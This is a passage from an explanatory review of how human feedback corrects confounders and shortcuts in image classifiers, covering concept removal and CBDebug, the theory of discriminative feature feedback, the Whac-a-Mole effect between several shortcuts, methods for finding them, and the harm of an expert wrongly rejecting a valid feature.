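People achieved over 80% of the gain of the program, which removed the same number of concepts but could check each removal's effect on test data. On average, they took 34 seconds per scenario and removed between three and four concepts. All 30 people improved the models on average across scenarios, but only eight improved them in every scenario. The comparison with random edits, a control that many other studies lack, shows that the choice of concepts mattered.

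Removing concepts can also leave a model with too little information. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had six people mark irrelevant concepts in concept bottleneck models, then compared simple removal with ordinary retraining and with their own method, CBDebug. They repeated the experiment with a language model marking the concepts instead of people. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds, where the background is the confounder, and on MetaShift, another set of photographs with misleading surroundings.

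| Correction | Waterbirds, people | Waterbirds, language model | MetaShift, people | MetaShift, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Removal | 13.9 | 2.5 | 73.9 | 79.6 |
| Removal and retraining | 33.2 | 38.0 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 58.3 | 89.3 | 87.5 |

These models had only 10 to 30 concepts, so Enouen and Galhotra suspect the models had neglected valid concepts in favour of backgrounds. A different type of model with 100 to 200 concepts improved slightly after removal alone. During ordinary retraining on the same confounded data, the classifier replaced the background concepts people had removed with new ones, such as "water" and "bamboo".

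CBDebug uses the rejected concepts to weight the training images. It scores every image for those concepts and pairs the scores with the image's label. It then shuffles the labels to make a second set of pairs, in which scores and labels are uncorrelated, and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier gives a pair a probability η of coming from the shuffled set, the image gets a weight of η/(1 − η). A waterbird on land might have η = 0.8 and a weight of 4, while a waterbird on water might have η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. CBDebug also blends pictures of rejected concepts into images with low weights, then retrains the model.

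The language model did about as well as the people, at much lower cost. However, it judged the concepts only by their names. A name like "beach" is enough to rule out a concept when the task is to identify birds, but names alone would not reveal that technicians at one hospital place a metal token on their X-rays. On Waterbirds, the results with human feedback varied by about 16 points between sessions, so the difference between 51.9% and 58.3% means little.

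### How many mistakes must a learner make?

There is a mathematical theory of how much feedback a learner needs when its teacher can point to features. Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the protocol, discriminative feature feedback, in 2018. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, extend the theory to any set of possible teachers. Each round has these steps:

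1. A new example x arrives.
2. The learner predicts a label and gives an earlier example x̂ with that label as its explanation.
3. If the label is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that is true of x but false of x̂.

For example, a learner might classify a horse as a zebra and show a picture of a zebra it had seen earlier. The teacher would reply that the new animal is a horse because, unlike the zebra, it has no stripes.

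Let 𝒯 be the set of possible teachers and H the labelled examples available at the start. M(A, 𝒯, H) is the largest number of mistakes that a learning algorithm A can make on any sequence of examples. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for the best deterministic algorithm

min M(A, 𝒯, H) = DFFdim(𝒯, H)

where the minimum is over all such algorithms. DFFdim is the length of the longest game in which an opponent can make every prediction wrong. The opponent chooses the examples and the teacher's replies, but the replies must always fit at least one teacher in 𝒯.

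In one version of the problem, R groups of examples each have a label and a rule with at most M conditions, and all other examples have a default label. The best algorithm makes at most R × M mistakes, however many examples arrive. With ten groups and two conditions each, the maximum is 20 mistakes. Roughly, each mistake can reveal one condition the learner was missing.

Feature feedback can prevent an unlimited number of mistakes. Suppose a picture belongs to the positive class if its brightness, between 0 and 1, is at least some unknown threshold. If the learner receives only labels, an opponent can keep choosing pictures with a brightness between those of the brightest known negative and the darkest known positive, and make every prediction wrong. If the teacher explains the first mistake by saying that one picture has a brightness of at least 0.37 and the other does not, the learner knows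 the threshold and makes no more mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that such a gap between learning with and without feature feedback exists for a class of teachers they define.

The theory also shows that even when a learner needs few corrections, a few wrong ones may do harm. In ordinary online learning, a finite mistake bound with a perfect teacher guarantees that some algorithm's average excess error tends to zero even if labels are occasionally wrong. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for feature feedback in general, although it holds for some sets of teachers.

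The main limitation for confounders is in step 3. As in active learning, a learner that relies on the grey square gets no correction while the square's shade matches the class, because its predictions are right. Explanatory interactive learning avoids this by also checking the reasons for correct predictions.

### Correcting one of several confounders

Feedback can also fail because people find one confounder and miss another. According to Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that correcting one shortcut can increase a model's reliance on others, and called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi explains how it can arise in a linear model where each feature has a strength s, which in one version is the logarithm of the odds that the feature agrees with the label. For a group of images in which the core feature is intact, the margin is

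s_core + Σ s(helpful) − Σ s(misleading)

The sums cover only the confounders that nobody has corrected. The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is above zero.

Suppose a model gives the bird a weight of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. When only the watermark is misleading, the margin is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the prediction is right. Correcting the background removes its support and leaves 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the prediction becomes wrong even though the watermark's weight hasn't changed. When the background and watermark are both misleading, the same correction raises the margin from −3.5 to −0.5. The worst case can therefore improve while another group gets worse. Every group is classified correctly once the core feature, here the bird, has more weight than all the uncorrected confounders combined, so it isn't always necessary to find them all.

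Alavi tested this on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, correcting the model with training images in which the confounders varied at random. Correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background correction, 85.8% with the watermark correction and 98.2% with both. In a harder test with eight artificial confounders, correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used AI tools for the proofs and experiments, so the results need independent confirmation.

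The test with eight confounders also shows that a common check, counting changed predictions, can miss confounders. Changing one confounder rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it, so this check found none in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the model's score found all eight. A tester who suspects several confounders should therefore record the scores as well as the predicted labels.

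*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that evaluations usually check only the shortcuts researchers already know about. How several shortcuts interact is also poorly understood. *MiMu* (2025) describes a method for reducing several at once but leaves their interactions to future work.

### Finding several confounders at once

Alavi's mistake-driven method looks for confounders by comparing images that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with images it classifies correctly and confidently. A captioning model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into guesses, such as "the background is a forest". The method tests each guess by editing images and measuring how the classifier's score changes.

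The method found both confounders in the bird photographs, although in one run it found the watermark only after the background had been corrected. It also found both in UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which the background and a second object are misleading. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR, which needs group labels. In these tests, however, the language model chose from a list of edits designed for the known confounders, which is much easier than inventing new ones.

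Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for patterns in the image regions a model uses. They compare three networks: the one under examination, a reference trained on roughly balanced data, and one that predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex. For each image, they divide each network's heat map into a grid and rank the cells. They then remove whatever the reference's ranking can explain and check where the other two networks still agree. Grouping images with similar results can reveal several shortcuts that an average over the whole dataset would hide. They found several distinct patterns within single datasets, but the method requires labels for the attribute, so someone must already suspect that the attribute matters.

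### Rejecting a valid feature

An expert can also reject a valid feature because it is unfamiliar. The corrected sugar beet network of Schramowski and colleagues, for example, relied mainly on wavelengths that people can't see. An expert who accepted only visible spots as evidence would have marked useful signs of infection as irrelevant.

If someone marked the core feature by mistake, an explanation penalty would move weight onto the confounder, the reverse of the linear example. Counterexamples based on the same mistake would change the core feature but keep the label. Alavi simulated this by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the original label. With only the background corrected, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%, and putting these errors in 5% of the training images lowered it to 63.4%.

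Even a few errors matter because the bird has to be a more reliable cue than the uncorrected watermark, which agreed with the label in 90% of the images. With balanced classes, the bird loses that advantage once more than 10% of the images have the wrong bird. If both confounders have been corrected, the bird remains useful until half of the images show the wrong one. Only 21% of the images belonged to the smaller class, which lowered these limits to about 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy collapsed in the experiment. Correcting the confounders thoroughly therefore makes a model more tolerant of mistakes about the core feature.

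Checking a sample of the edits can catch this kind of error. Alavi's program initially flagged the bird itself as suspicious, because changing it had a large effect on the score. All 50 edited images in the inspected sample had the wrong label. Without this check, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. When an expert is unsure about a feature, it is safer to leave it unmarked until tests show whether it still predicts the label at another hospital or with another camera.

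### Gaze and written instructions

Eye tracking could collect region marks while a radiologist reads images, with no extra work. But people also look at things to rule them out, so gaze would be a noisy way of marking regions as relevant. It would also have the usual weaknesses of region marks.

A written instruction such as "ignore the background" covers a whole dataset, but a program has to convert it into masks, concept directions or edited images, and that step can fail even if the instruction is right. When Alavi replaced the ready-made edits with a text-guided image editor, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0%, compared with 94.1% using the ready-made edits.
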